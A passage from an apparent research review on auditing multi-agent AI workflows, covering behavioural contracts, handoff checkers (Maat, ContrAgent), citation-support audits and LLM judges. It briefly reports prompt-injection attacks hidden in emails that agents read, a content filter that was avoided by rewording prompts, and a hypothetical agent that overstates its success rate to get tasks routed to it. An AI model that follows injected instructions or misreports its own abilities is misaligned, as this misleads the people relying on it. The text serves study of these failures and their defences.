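P(whenever soft compliance falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

Soft compliance is the share of soft rules the agent keeps at a given step. Suppose a contract has ten soft rules, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent must keep every hard rule throughout the session in at least 95% of sessions. It must also recover within three steps whenever it breaks two or more soft rules at once, again in at least 95% of sessions.

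Different sessions may fail each guarantee, so a company can count on only 90% of sessions meeting both. An agent can also break the same soft rule at every step and still comply, because the limit allows it to meet only nine out of ten soft rules. If that rule requires a date with every figure, the agent could leave out every date. A rule that matters by itself should therefore be a hard rule.

Bhardwaj uses a calculation to show why recovery matters. An agent with a 99% chance of following its rules at each step has only a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that every violation is repaired is at least 95% (1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05). The calculation assumes that violations are independent, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a rule will probably break it repeatedly and may fail to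 repair the violation each time.

### The drift bound

An agent may also move away from its intended behaviour gradually. Bhardwaj measures this drift on a scale from 0 to 1 by combining the share of broken rules with the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and its mix in approved sessions. The mathematical model of drift is

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

where D is the drift, α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term adds random variation of size σ. The correction grows with the drift until the two effects balance at α/γ.

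As an invented example, suppose α is 0.02 per step and γ is 0.2. Average drift would reach 0.4 after 20 steps without correction. With correction, an agent that starts at zero has an average drift of about 0.063 after five steps and 0.086 after ten. Its average drift approaches 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, where the correction (0.2 × 0.1) cancels the new drift. Doubling γ would halve this limit to 0.05.

Individual sessions vary around this average. In the long run, the probability that drift exceeds α/γ by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). With σ = 0.02, drift would exceed 0.2 at most 0.7% of the time.

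The condition that γ exceeds α only ensures that the average is below 1, the top of the scale, so the bound is useful only if γ is much larger than α. A company also has to estimate both rates from its own agent, and they may change. For example, early instructions may have less influence on the model as a session gets longer, which would increase α.

Bhardwaj's own data only partly fit the model, which predicts that drift rises quickly at first and then levels off. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 showed almost the opposite pattern: drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the last one. Drift in the other three LLMs also increased in the second half. The highest average at any turn was 0.264, but drift was still rising when the sessions ended, so the data can't show where it would stop.

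### What the experiments show about behavioural contracts

The paper's only author, Bhardwaj, is a manager at the consultancy Accenture and has a patent pending. In the main experiment, seven models from six vendors acted as financial advisers in 420 sessions of six turns each. In half of the sessions, the agent had the contract's rules in its prompt, and software monitored it and prompted it to correct soft violations. The other half had neither the rules nor the corrections. GPT-4o-mini judged every response against 12 rules.

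Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it. The improvement was statistically significant for only two models, Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4% to 94.6%). The software only logged hard violations and didn't try to correct them, so the gain probably came from putting the rules in the prompt.

The results for soft rules are harder to explain. The evaluator found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, depending on the model, but only 0 to 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, in which contracts reveal violations that were there all along. However, the same evaluator checked both groups against the same rules, so it should have found such violations in both. Taken literally, the figures mean that agents with a contract broke more soft rules, but the evaluator may have treated the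 two groups differently, which would make the comparison unreliable.

The experiments also don't show that contracts reduce drift, because Bhardwaj reports no drift score for agents without a contract. In the closest test, which removed parts of the contract, average drift was the same to three decimal places in all five versions. For GPT-5.2, for example, it was 0.084 with and without recovery. Bhardwaj concludes that drift monitoring works independently of the other parts. But if recovery reduces drift, as the theorem assumes, drift should have been higher without recovery.

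Separate sessions with different prompts gave identical averages, which is also surprising. The experiment used about 5,200 tokens per session, compared with about 24,500 in the main experiment, although both had six turns. Until somebody repeats it, this experiment is weak evidence about which parts of a contract work.

For links between agents, the most useful part of the framework is a set of four conditions under which two contracts fit together:

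1. The first agent's output has the type that the second agent expects.
2. That output, together with the conditions on the handoff, guarantees the second agent's precondition.
3. The first agent's rules don't permit any action that the second agent's rules forbid.
4. If the first agent has to repair its work, the result still meets the second agent's precondition.

The supplier workflow fails the second condition if the writer needs a 2026 figure and nothing on the link guarantees one. The third condition seems too strict for teams of specialists. The researcher is allowed to open filings and the writer is not, which breaks the condition even though dividing the work this way is sensible.

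Bhardwaj tested these conditions on 50 artificial records of a loan application that passes through three agents. The software found every planted violation, but the records already contained the values it needed, so the test shows only that it applies its own rules consistently. All the experiments with live models used a single financial adviser, so none tested a handoff.

### Maat: checking each handoff

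*Maat* tests handoffs between live agents. The software, built by Uliana Elina of the company SynWe Group, compares each handoff with an "anchor", a versioned record of what the workflow is allowed to do. The anchor can contain approved prices, customer identities, payment limits and tax rules. The check uses no language model, so the same message, anchor and settings always give the same verdict.

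In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount although the contract allows 10%. The message is complete and the arithmetic is right, so it passes a format check. Maat compares the discount with the anchor and stops the message before the invoicing agent receives it. It also compares values across handoffs. In one test, it found the same product priced at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 on three online marketplaces.

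The developer tested six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, including invoicing, hospital triage and insurance claims. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 522 trials contained deliberate errors in the data, and ordinary code scored the results.

The first version of the paper claimed that the checks improved the scores in all six workflows. The developer withdrew the claim after finding that some of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped a run, whether or not anything was wrong. Of the 94 runs Maat had stopped, 45 contained the deliberate error, 13 contained another real error, and one needed a person's decision. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

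The corrected scores improved by between 7.7% and 29.1% in five workflows and hardly changed in software development. But this comparison excludes runs that ended in false alarms, which left only 9 of 25 pairs of runs in hospital triage. When the developer counted false alarms as failed work, four of the six workflows scored worse with Maat than without it. In the first comparison, runs that stopped at a real error received full marks even though they produced no result, so the gain reflects harm avoided as well as work completed.

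The developer has since fixed the faults behind the false alarms, but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs. Outsiders can read the benchmark results but not the internal rules, which are proprietary. An auditor who relies on Maat's verdicts would need at least the anchor, the settings and the messages to check a sample by hand.

### ContrAgent: checking a whole session

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. A company may allow refunds, but only after an approval, and then a correct refund message can still come too early. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks such rules over the sequence of an agent's tool calls. They write the refund rule as

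(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund

where U means "until" and G means "always". Either no refund happens until there is an approval, or no refund happens at all. The software turns the rule into a small program that updates its state after every action. It can block a forbidden call before the tool runs, or read a recorded session afterwards.

Each contract separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. For example, an agent might have to stay within an authorised refund limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about it. If that information is invalid, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. Some duties can be met at any time before the run ends. If every refund requires a confirmation message at some point, the agent hasn't broken the rule while it still has time to send one.

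The researchers, from UC Berkeley and the company Sponsio Labs, tested live enforcement on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent handled 40 tasks in each of seven areas of customer service, and each area had a written procedure.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
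| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model blocked almost all forbidden tasks, but it also stopped most of the permitted work. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's block rate for forbidden tasks fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

The same contracts did less well on recorded sessions from 23 models. ContrAgent wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of the safe sessions for 19 of the models, but it found only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe ones. It found 55% of the 95 unsafe sessions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, because correcting the most influential input to the checks raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points. The live result may therefore not carry over to a company's own procedures.

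ContrAgent was also tested on replays of recorded attacks in which outsiders had hidden instructions in emails and other material that the agent read. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. This result is probably optimistic, because the contracts' criteria for legitimate recipients came from the benchmark's reference solutions. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call for ContrAgent to block.

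ContrAgent treats other agents as part of an agent's surroundings. It can test whether one agent has read data written by another, but Xiao and colleagues leave for future work contracts that combine several agents. A rule such as the $40 compensation cap would need a contract for the whole system, with one running total per customer shared by all the agents.

### Agentic Behavior Engineering: contracts at three levels

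In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, proposes first writing that system contract, which covers the final result, the total budget and actions that no agent may take. Each agent then has a contract for its own job, and an interaction contract covers each link where responsibility, evidence or permissions change. Song's proposal is a method of working, whereas Maat and ContrAgent are programs.

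Three rules apply to every handoff. The first is that delegation can't add permissions:

allowed(worker) ⊆ allowed(delegating agent) ∩ authority(original user)

Software outside the model calculates these permissions at each handoff. In the workplace with confidential records that Ma and colleagues simulated, this rule could have prevented many of the disclosures, because the HR specialist would have had no more access than the employee who asked. The rule could also block legitimate work, because an HR agent may need to open a full record to answer a question the employee is entitled to ask, such as whether a colleague is on leave. The company would then need a separate tool that returns only the permitted answer.

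Under the second rule, a message must keep verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in separate fields, and the receiving agent can't relabel a hypothesis as a fact without checking it. Under the third, each handoff names one agent as the owner of any change to outside records, and the other agents may only propose changes.

Song also separates missing evidence from a confirmed absence. Suppose the researcher searches for the supplier's 2026 filing and the search service times out. The timeout doesn't show that no filing exists, but the researcher might still fall back on the 2024 one. Song would label the search result a lookup error, to distinguish it from a successful search that found nothing and from an outdated result. After a lookup error on required evidence, the only acceptable responses are to withhold the figure and name what is missing, or to ask a person to decide.

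This method has much less evidence behind it than the other two. Song illustrates it with a set of test cases about allocating capacity and an invented workflow for approving product reviews, and says neither is a controlled experiment. The handoff rules are plausible and address failures that Ma and colleagues observed, but it is unclear how much they reduce errors or how often they stop useful work.

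### What a valid handoff can still get wrong

A message can satisfy its contract and still leave out something the user asked for. Suppose the buyer also requires revenue in the supplier report to exclude businesses the supplier has sold. The planner asks the researcher only for "revenue from the 2026 filing", and the researcher returns a total that includes a sold division. The message passes all four layers because the form is complete, the year is right, the figure appears in the filing and the researcher had permission to send it.

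A digital signature wouldn't help, because the planner itself left out the rule. The signature can prove that the planner sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. It also wouldn't help if the planner weakened "use only 2026 filings" to "use 2026 filings where possible".

To catch such losses, the software can store the buyer's original requirements where the agents can't edit them and give each requirement an identifier. The planner would then have to assign every identifier to at least one agent, and ordinary code could list any it missed. The agents should receive the stored text rather than the planner's paraphrase, and a fingerprint of the text would reveal any later change. Song gives each rule a permanent identifier and automatically checks that it has at least one test scenario and one evaluator. Code could check the planner's assignments in the same way.

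This would show that the requirement reached the researcher but not that the researcher followed it, so the final check has to go back to the stored list. For the rule about sold businesses, a person or program has to read the filing and decide whether the revenue figure includes them. A field labelled "excludes_sold_businesses: true" would contain only the researcher's own statement and, like the extra approval fields in Ma and colleagues' discount experiment, wouldn't prove that anybody had checked.

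An agent's description of its own abilities raises the same problem. Suppose three agents succeed at a task 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The first two report their true rates, and the third claims 95%. An orchestrator that picks the highest claim would always choose the third agent and succeed 60% of the time, while picking at random would average about 77%. A contract that requires "a declared success rate above 90%" would accept only the third agent, because the first declares exactly 90%.

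Verified identities wouldn't solve this either, since they prove which agent made the claim but not that the claim is true. The orchestrator needs test results that the agents can't edit. They should list the task, the number of tests and the exact agent version, because a new model or prompt can change the agent's performance. Song keeps qualification scores with the list of versions in each release and requires new tests when a provider replaces a model.

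Ma and colleagues' routing experiment shows how such a rule could work. A condition on the link could require that an agent catch the decisive clause at a measured rate of at least 80%, which the legal agent would meet and the general analyst wouldn't. If no qualified agent could meet the twelve-hour deadline, the software would ask a person whether to extend it or accept the risk, instead of letting the orchestrator decide silently. But a rate measured on standard contracts may not apply to an unusual one.

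### What contracts cost

Somebody has to turn policies into rules and keep the rules up to date. In Maat's invoicing test, the anchor contained one customer's terms but the software applied it to five customers, so the rules based on it were meaningful for only one. A live system would need the right terms for each customer and a new version whenever those terms changed. Song expects that the time of subject experts will usually limit this work more than engineering will.

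ContrAgent used a language model to draft formal rules from written policies, then translated the rules back into ordinary language so that people could review them. It also tested whether the rules contradicted one another, but such a test can't find a rule that the model left out.

A mistake in a contract affects every run the contract applies to. Of Maat's 35 false alarms, 22 happened because a record of earlier failures carried over into new trials and made the checks too strict. Another eight occurred because the software treated a correct empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing information. Four more occurred because the anchor required a payment on insurance claims that the agents had rightly refused.

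Even rare false rejections add up across links. If each of five links wrongly rejects 1% of correct messages, and these mistakes are independent, the contracts will stop nearly 5% of correct runs. Contracts can also interfere with other safeguards. Bhardwaj found that words such as "prohibited" in the contract text triggered a cloud provider's content filter, which blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions until he changed the wording and chose a less strict filter.

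A trivial rule can also dominate the results. When Xiao and colleagues applied contracts to recorded customer-service sessions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25% to 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but it completed no task all four times without a violation. Almost all of its successful sessions broke a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of the tasks in all four attempts with no violation. An auditor should therefore report which rules an agent broke as well as how many.

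Code can check whether a year is 2026, but many requirements, such as a fair summary or a professional tone, can't be reduced to simple comparisons. Bhardwaj's software takes less than 10 milliseconds to check a rule such as "tone score of at least 0.7", but another program has to produce the score first. In the live experiments, a language model judged the responses, which adds time and can introduce errors. Song allows the judge to return "indeterminate" and counts this as a failure for safety rules. This is cautious, but it means more correct messages will need a person's attention.

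A company can limit the damage by first running a new contract in warning mode, which Maat supports. In this mode, the software records what it would have stopped, but the workflow continues. People can then review the warnings and correct the rules before the contract blocks any work.

They should also investigate rules that never produce a warning. Every message may have been correct, but *Maat* lists other explanations: the error never arose in the tests, an earlier check stopped the run, an agent corrected the mistake itself, or the rule looked at the wrong field. To tell these apart, the company can send a message with a known error over the link. For the supplier report, this would be a figure labelled "2024". If the message reaches the writer, the contract isn't working.

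## Are the final claims supported by the retrieved sources?

Often they aren't. In recent tests of research agents, between 7% and 94% of claims or citations passed a support check, depending on the system and on what the researchers counted. To judge a single claim, an auditor has to ask four separate questions:

| Question | How to check | The $48 million in the supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for the document outside the workflow | Yes, it is a real 2024 filing |
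| Did the workflow retrieve it? | Look for the document in the trace | Yes, the researcher agent opened it |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the passage | Only partly, because the sentence reads as current and the figure is old |
| Is the claim true? | Compare it with other good evidence | Unknown until somebody opens the 2026 filing |

Groundedness measures whether a claim is supported by the retrieved sources, not whether it is true. A grounded claim is false if its source is wrong, and an ungrounded claim can be true by luck. Groundedness also doesn't measure whether a claim follows the buyer's rule, since "$48 million, according to the 2024 filing" would be well supported.

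The question of whether sources support a claim is older than research agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Rashkin and colleagues, who in 2023 defined when a statement is "attributable to an identified source" and showed that people can judge this reliably. In the same year, Gao and colleagues introduced citation recall, the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision, roughly the share of citations that contribute support. Another 2023 study audited commercial search engines that write their own answers and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

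### How to check a claim

The auditor first splits the report into claims. Most tools split it by sentence, which is too coarse for "Revenue rose to $48 million and debt fell", because a source may support only one of its two claims. The tool also has to decide which citation belongs to which claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This fits the way models usually cite, but it may also attribute a sentence to a source that the model didn't use to write it.

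The next step is to find the cited passage. The copy saved in the trace is usually best, because a web page can change or disappear after the run. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the saved copies and discards any cited address that the system never retrieved. The short previews on a search page are not enough. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, excludes them and gives its LLM judge only passages from the source itself.

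The auditor then asks whether the passage supports the whole claim, including its date, unit and conditions. A source can be on the right topic and still not support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

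Finally, the auditor records a verdict. *CompareDR* uses five: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. Its judge separately assesses whether the claim is true, and can use other sources to do so. Many tools record only a pass or a fail. In the check that Onweller and colleagues use, a claim fails whether the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. An auditor should record these cases separately, because a contradicted claim needs a correction, while a claim that the source doesn't mention may only need a better citation.

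Suppose a longer version of the supplier report makes ten claims, and eight of them have citations. The cited passages fully support six. One of the other two claims is that revenue and profit both rose, but the cited page covers only revenue, so the support is partial. The other is that debt fell, and the cited filing shows that it rose. The auditor can then report two percentages:

- Supported share of cited claims: 6 / 8 = 75%
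- Supported share of all claims: 6 / 10 = 60%

A developer could raise the 75% to 100% by deleting the citations from the two failed claims, which would make the report worse but leave the 60% unchanged. An audit report should therefore give both percentages with their counts, and list partial support separately. The 60% assumes that every claim needs a citation. If one of the uncited sentences only explains how the report is organised, the 60% becomes 6 / 9, or 67%.

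### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) is a set of 100 research tasks that many later studies reuse. DRACO is a newer set of 100 tasks from real use of the search company Perplexity's products. The table's results for both sets come from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

| Test | Systems | What the figure measures | Result |
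|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Commercial research agents and models with search | Whether the cited page supports the claim | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
| DRACO | Research agents | A score for citation quality | 65% for the best system |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models | Whether the cited page supports the claim | 39% to 77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source multi-agent systems | Share of claims needing a citation that have a supporting one | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% |

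The rows differ in tasks, checkers and denominators, so they don't show that citations have become worse since 2025. The models in the original DeepResearch Bench results, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also out of date.

Onweller and colleagues gave each model a web search tool and 130 questions. For every commercial model, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who only clicks on the links will therefore overestimate how well the citations support the claims.

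The cited pages also supported a smaller share of claims as the models searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, they supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine correctly. This is plausible, but a report based on two calls probably also makes fewer and simpler claims. The percentages at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

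Hirsch and colleagues tested the three open-source systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, using 20 of its tasks. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%, so a high rank for report quality is weak evidence of good citations. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model and often cited real sources for invented statistics. MS-Agent sometimes cited its internal notes by number instead of the documents they were based on. A reader can't check such a citation, but the claim may be correct.

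### How often are the checkers wrong?

Language models made most of the judgements behind these percentages. Leung and colleagues, from the same group at the consultancy PwC as Onweller, tested eight models as citation checkers. They wrote one long report on 25 topics, inserted errors and extracted 624 claim-citation pairs. Six models proposed the labels used as correct answers, and a person reviewed every label.

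The checkers' agreement with these labels on support ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. The differences between checkers could be due to chance, even though the most expensive one cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, so a company can't rely on price to choose a checker.

The checkers rejected about 86% of the subtlest deliberate errors and nearly all of the obvious ones. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. These rates are rough, because only about 115 of the 624 pairs had full support and all of them came from one report that the researchers made difficult on purpose.

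If the checker that Onweller and colleagues used was similarly strict, their range of 39% to 77% is too low. They calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, which may not have removed the problem. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 30% of good citations and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. If 80% of a system's citations are good, the checker will report 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%. An auditor who has measured both error rates on a hand-labelled sample can reverse the calculation:

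true share = (reported share − rate of wrong acceptance) / (1 − rate of wrong rejection − rate of wrong acceptance)

Here the formula gives (0.57 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.80. It corrects the average but doesn't show which of the rejected citations were good. Someone still has to read the passage to judge a particular claim.

Hirsch and colleagues compared their checker with people on 50 sentences from AI-Q. The checker chose the same label as the people in 76% of cases (kappa 0.62). Two people who labelled the sentences independently had a kappa of 0.71, so the checker agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with each other.

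### Numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The $48 million in the supplier report is a similar case. Simply searching for the number would miss most of these errors, since this method accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers.

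The researchers therefore wrote a checker that also looks at context, using ordinary code instead of a language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, and scores how many words the entry's label shares with the text around the claim. It then repeats this with up to ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if the reported number reaches a minimum score and scores higher than every alternative.

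In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a file entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified it. In another, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That number occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting, and the checker did not certify the claim.

Human annotators agreed with 78 of the checker's 85 certificates (92%). But the checker certified only 23% of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the others (57% in one sample and 72% in another). So a person needs to review claims without a certificate rather than count them as false. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable claims than the checker but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

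### When an auditor can recompute a number

An auditor can recalculate a number if they have its components and know the rule that connects them. If the supplier report claims that revenue grew by 20%, the auditor needs only the two annual figures, for example $40 million and $48 million. The auditor can't check a claim that the supplier is "well managed" this way because it contains no number, and can't recalculate a survey percentage without the survey data.

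Company filings suit this kind of check because many use XBRL, a format that labels each number with its accounting concept, period and unit. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for inconsistent numbers in such filings. In the paper's example, a filing reports total assets of 100, but its current assets of 60 and non-current assets of 45 add up to 105. Two agents search the filing and the accounting rules, a third directs further work if they disagree, and ordinary code does the arithmetic.

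The researchers tested the system on 1,000 known errors from 548 filings. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the reported value and the value that should have been reported. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three agents were correct in 87.7% of cases, compared with 68.6% for a single agent with the same tools. But the code alone, without any language model, reached 86.7%. The agents corrected eleven of the code's mistakes and introduced one. With three of the six models tested, the full system did worse than the code alone.

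The checks in code mattered much more than the number of agents. In a smaller test with 300 cases, removing the checks lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 60 with GPT-6.1-sol.

Every test case contained an error, so these results can't show how often AUDITFLOW would raise a false alarm about a correct filing.

### How support is lost between agents

To find where citations fail, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with what that agent received. They distinguish four errors:

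- The input doesn't support the sentence (hallucination).
- The input supports it, but only through text that had no citation.
- The input had citations, and the agent left them all out.
- The agent kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

Claims most often lost their support in the sources when an agent combined several documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from a single document had an error, compared with 62.0% of the summaries of all the documents found in one search and 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher agents' notes. Part of the difference may be due to model size, since the researcher agents run on a much smaller model than the orchestrator.

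The orchestrator made errors in 30.9% of its sentences, yet the method attributed to it 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. This is partly because the method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that made an error. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. An auditor should therefore keep tracing a claim back to its original source even after finding one error.

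Some false claims reach the report with their citations intact. In one case, a search agent invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator agents accurately repeated what they received, so only a comparison with the source document could reveal the error.

Two changes each raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70% in a test on 50 tasks. One was telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the other was giving it the original snippets instead of the researcher agents' notes. The standard errors were three to four points, so this is only modest evidence, but both changes are easy to try.

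### Labels for the use of information

The first section mentioned four of *BLADE*'s labels for how an agent uses what it receives. The table adds two more, with variations on the supplier report as examples:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful use | The researcher sends "$48 million (2026 filing)", and the writer repeats both the figure and the source |
| Unverified adoption | The researcher guesses "probably $48 million", and the writer states it as a fact |
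| Inapplicable use | The figure comes from the 2024 filing, and the writer uses it in a report about 2026 |
| Misinterpretation | The researcher sends revenue, and the writer calls it profit |
| Propagation | The researcher types $84 million by mistake, and the writer repeats it |
| Correction | The researcher types $84 million, and the checker opens the filing and restores $48 million |

Three other labels cover corrections that introduce a new error, sources the agent didn't use, and cases where the trace doesn't show what happened. The labels can overlap. In the original supplier report, a reviewer could also label the writer's use of the wrong filing as propagation, because the researcher had already picked it.

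The method uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then labels how each step used its most likely sources (at most two), given the task's requirements. Finally, it uses the whole trace and the labels to choose the decisive error, which may be in a step that has no label.

On 1,228 failed runs from five test sets, this method found the decisive step in 57.6% of cases on average, compared with 52.0% when Jev read the trace without labels. Knowing only which steps relied on which gave mixed results, but adding the labels to that information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets where the researchers tested this. How an agent used a source therefore seems more informative than where the source came from.

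The labels are less useful for natural failures than for errors that researchers inserted, which most of the runs contained. In the largest set of runs with inserted errors, 59.5% of the decisions labelled as introducing an error were the decisive step. In the naturally failed runs, only 11.9% were, though this is still about twice the 5.2% for decisions without such a label. The tests measured whether the method found the right step, not whether the labels were correct.

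### Conflicts that disappear before the final report

Even if every claim in a report has a supporting source, the report may leave out another source that contradicts one of the claims. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (November 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took eleven tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs, and changed some numbers so that the documents contradicted one another in 73 places.

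Three models did each task twice under each of three arrangements, with about the same budget. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, an orchestrator could delegate work and read documents itself. In the third, the orchestrator had to delegate all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents.

| Share of conflicts | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
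|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the agent in charge | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report included both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the workers together read the largest number of conflicting figures, but the reports flagged the fewest conflicts. The workers had read both figures in 301 cases, but their messages included both in only 106 of these (35.2%). A worker who sees only one of the figures has no reason to think it is unusual, and may leave it out of a summary.

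The reports also flagged conflicts more often when the same worker had read both figures. In those cases, they flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% when a single agent handled the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, the reports flagged 10.0%, and the single agent flagged 18.9%. Even when both figures reached the orchestrator, it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts if the figures came from different workers.

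The difference between 16.2% and 13.2% could be due to chance, and one of the three models did slightly better with required delegation than alone. The loss between reading and reporting is far too large to be chance. But the study covers only numerical conflicts that the researchers planted. Required delegation also stopped the orchestrator from opening any documents, so the results are evidence against strictly divided reading, not against delegation in general. Optional delegation did best with all three models.

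Checking the final claims one by one wouldn't reveal such a conflict. Suppose one worker finds revenue of $48 million in the supplier's 2026 filing, and another finds $52 million for the same year in an investor presentation but doesn't report it. The final report gives $48 million with a correct citation, so the claim passes. To find the conflict, the auditor has to search the retrieved documents for other values of the same quantity. A developer could make this easier by having every worker fill in a form like the one in the researcher's contract, so ordinary code can compare the figures before the writer starts.

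### When two agents agree because they share a source

Agreement between agents can also be misleading. Suppose one agent finds the $48 million in a news article and another finds it in a business database. The orchestrator reports that two sources confirm the figure, but both the journalist and the database company took it from the 2024 filing. This is false corroboration, which Ma and colleagues list as an interaction risk but did not test.

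A claim backed by two sources is better supported if the sources are independent. If two independent sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both copied the same document, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens in multi-agent workflows, but two of the studies above show how it could. MS-Agent's citations to its own notes could make one agent's summary look like a separate source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar fault in an early version of their checker, which counted the text of the agent's own paper as evidence and so could have verified a number in the paper against the paper itself. They then excluded the paper and the agent's code and notes, and accepted only result files.

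An auditor should therefore count original documents instead of agents or links. To find the original, the auditor opens each cited page, checks where its author got the figure, and repeats this until they reach the document that first reported it. A record such as LEDGER can connect the claim to the page that the agent opened, but the trace usually doesn't include the earlier sources. Identical wording, the same unusual rounding or the same mistake on two pages suggests a common origin.

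When two agents read the same original document, their findings still rest on one source. Their agreement is some evidence that they read it correctly, but weaker evidence if both run on the same model, which may misread a table the same way twice. If the auditor can't find the original, they can report the earliest document found and treat all the pages that depend on it as one source.

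## Can a language model be relied on to do the audit?

A language model can be relied on for only part of the audit, and only after people have tested it on runs with known errors. Companies use LLM judges (language models that label, score or audit another system's work) mainly because people can't read everything. A trace can run to thousands of lines. At the speed of TRAIL's annotators, one person would need more than 1,800 hours, or about a working year, to get through 1,000 traces. An LLM auditor that Ma and colleagues tested needed about seven minutes per trace.

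Before a company uses a judge's verdicts, it should find out:

- what share of real errors the judge misses
- how often it flags sound work
- whether the evidence it cites supports its findings
- how closely its labels agree with those of experts

It needs all four because a judge can do well on one and badly on the rest. For instance, a judge that flags every run misses no problems, but it also flags the runs that have none.

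### Agreement with experts

Cemri and colleagues tested their labeller, OpenAI's o1, on traces that experts had already labelled. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.58 when its prompt contained no labelled examples, and 0.77 when examples were added. With examples, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (its recall), so it missed nearly one in four. The experts had also marked 83% of the failures it marked (its precision).

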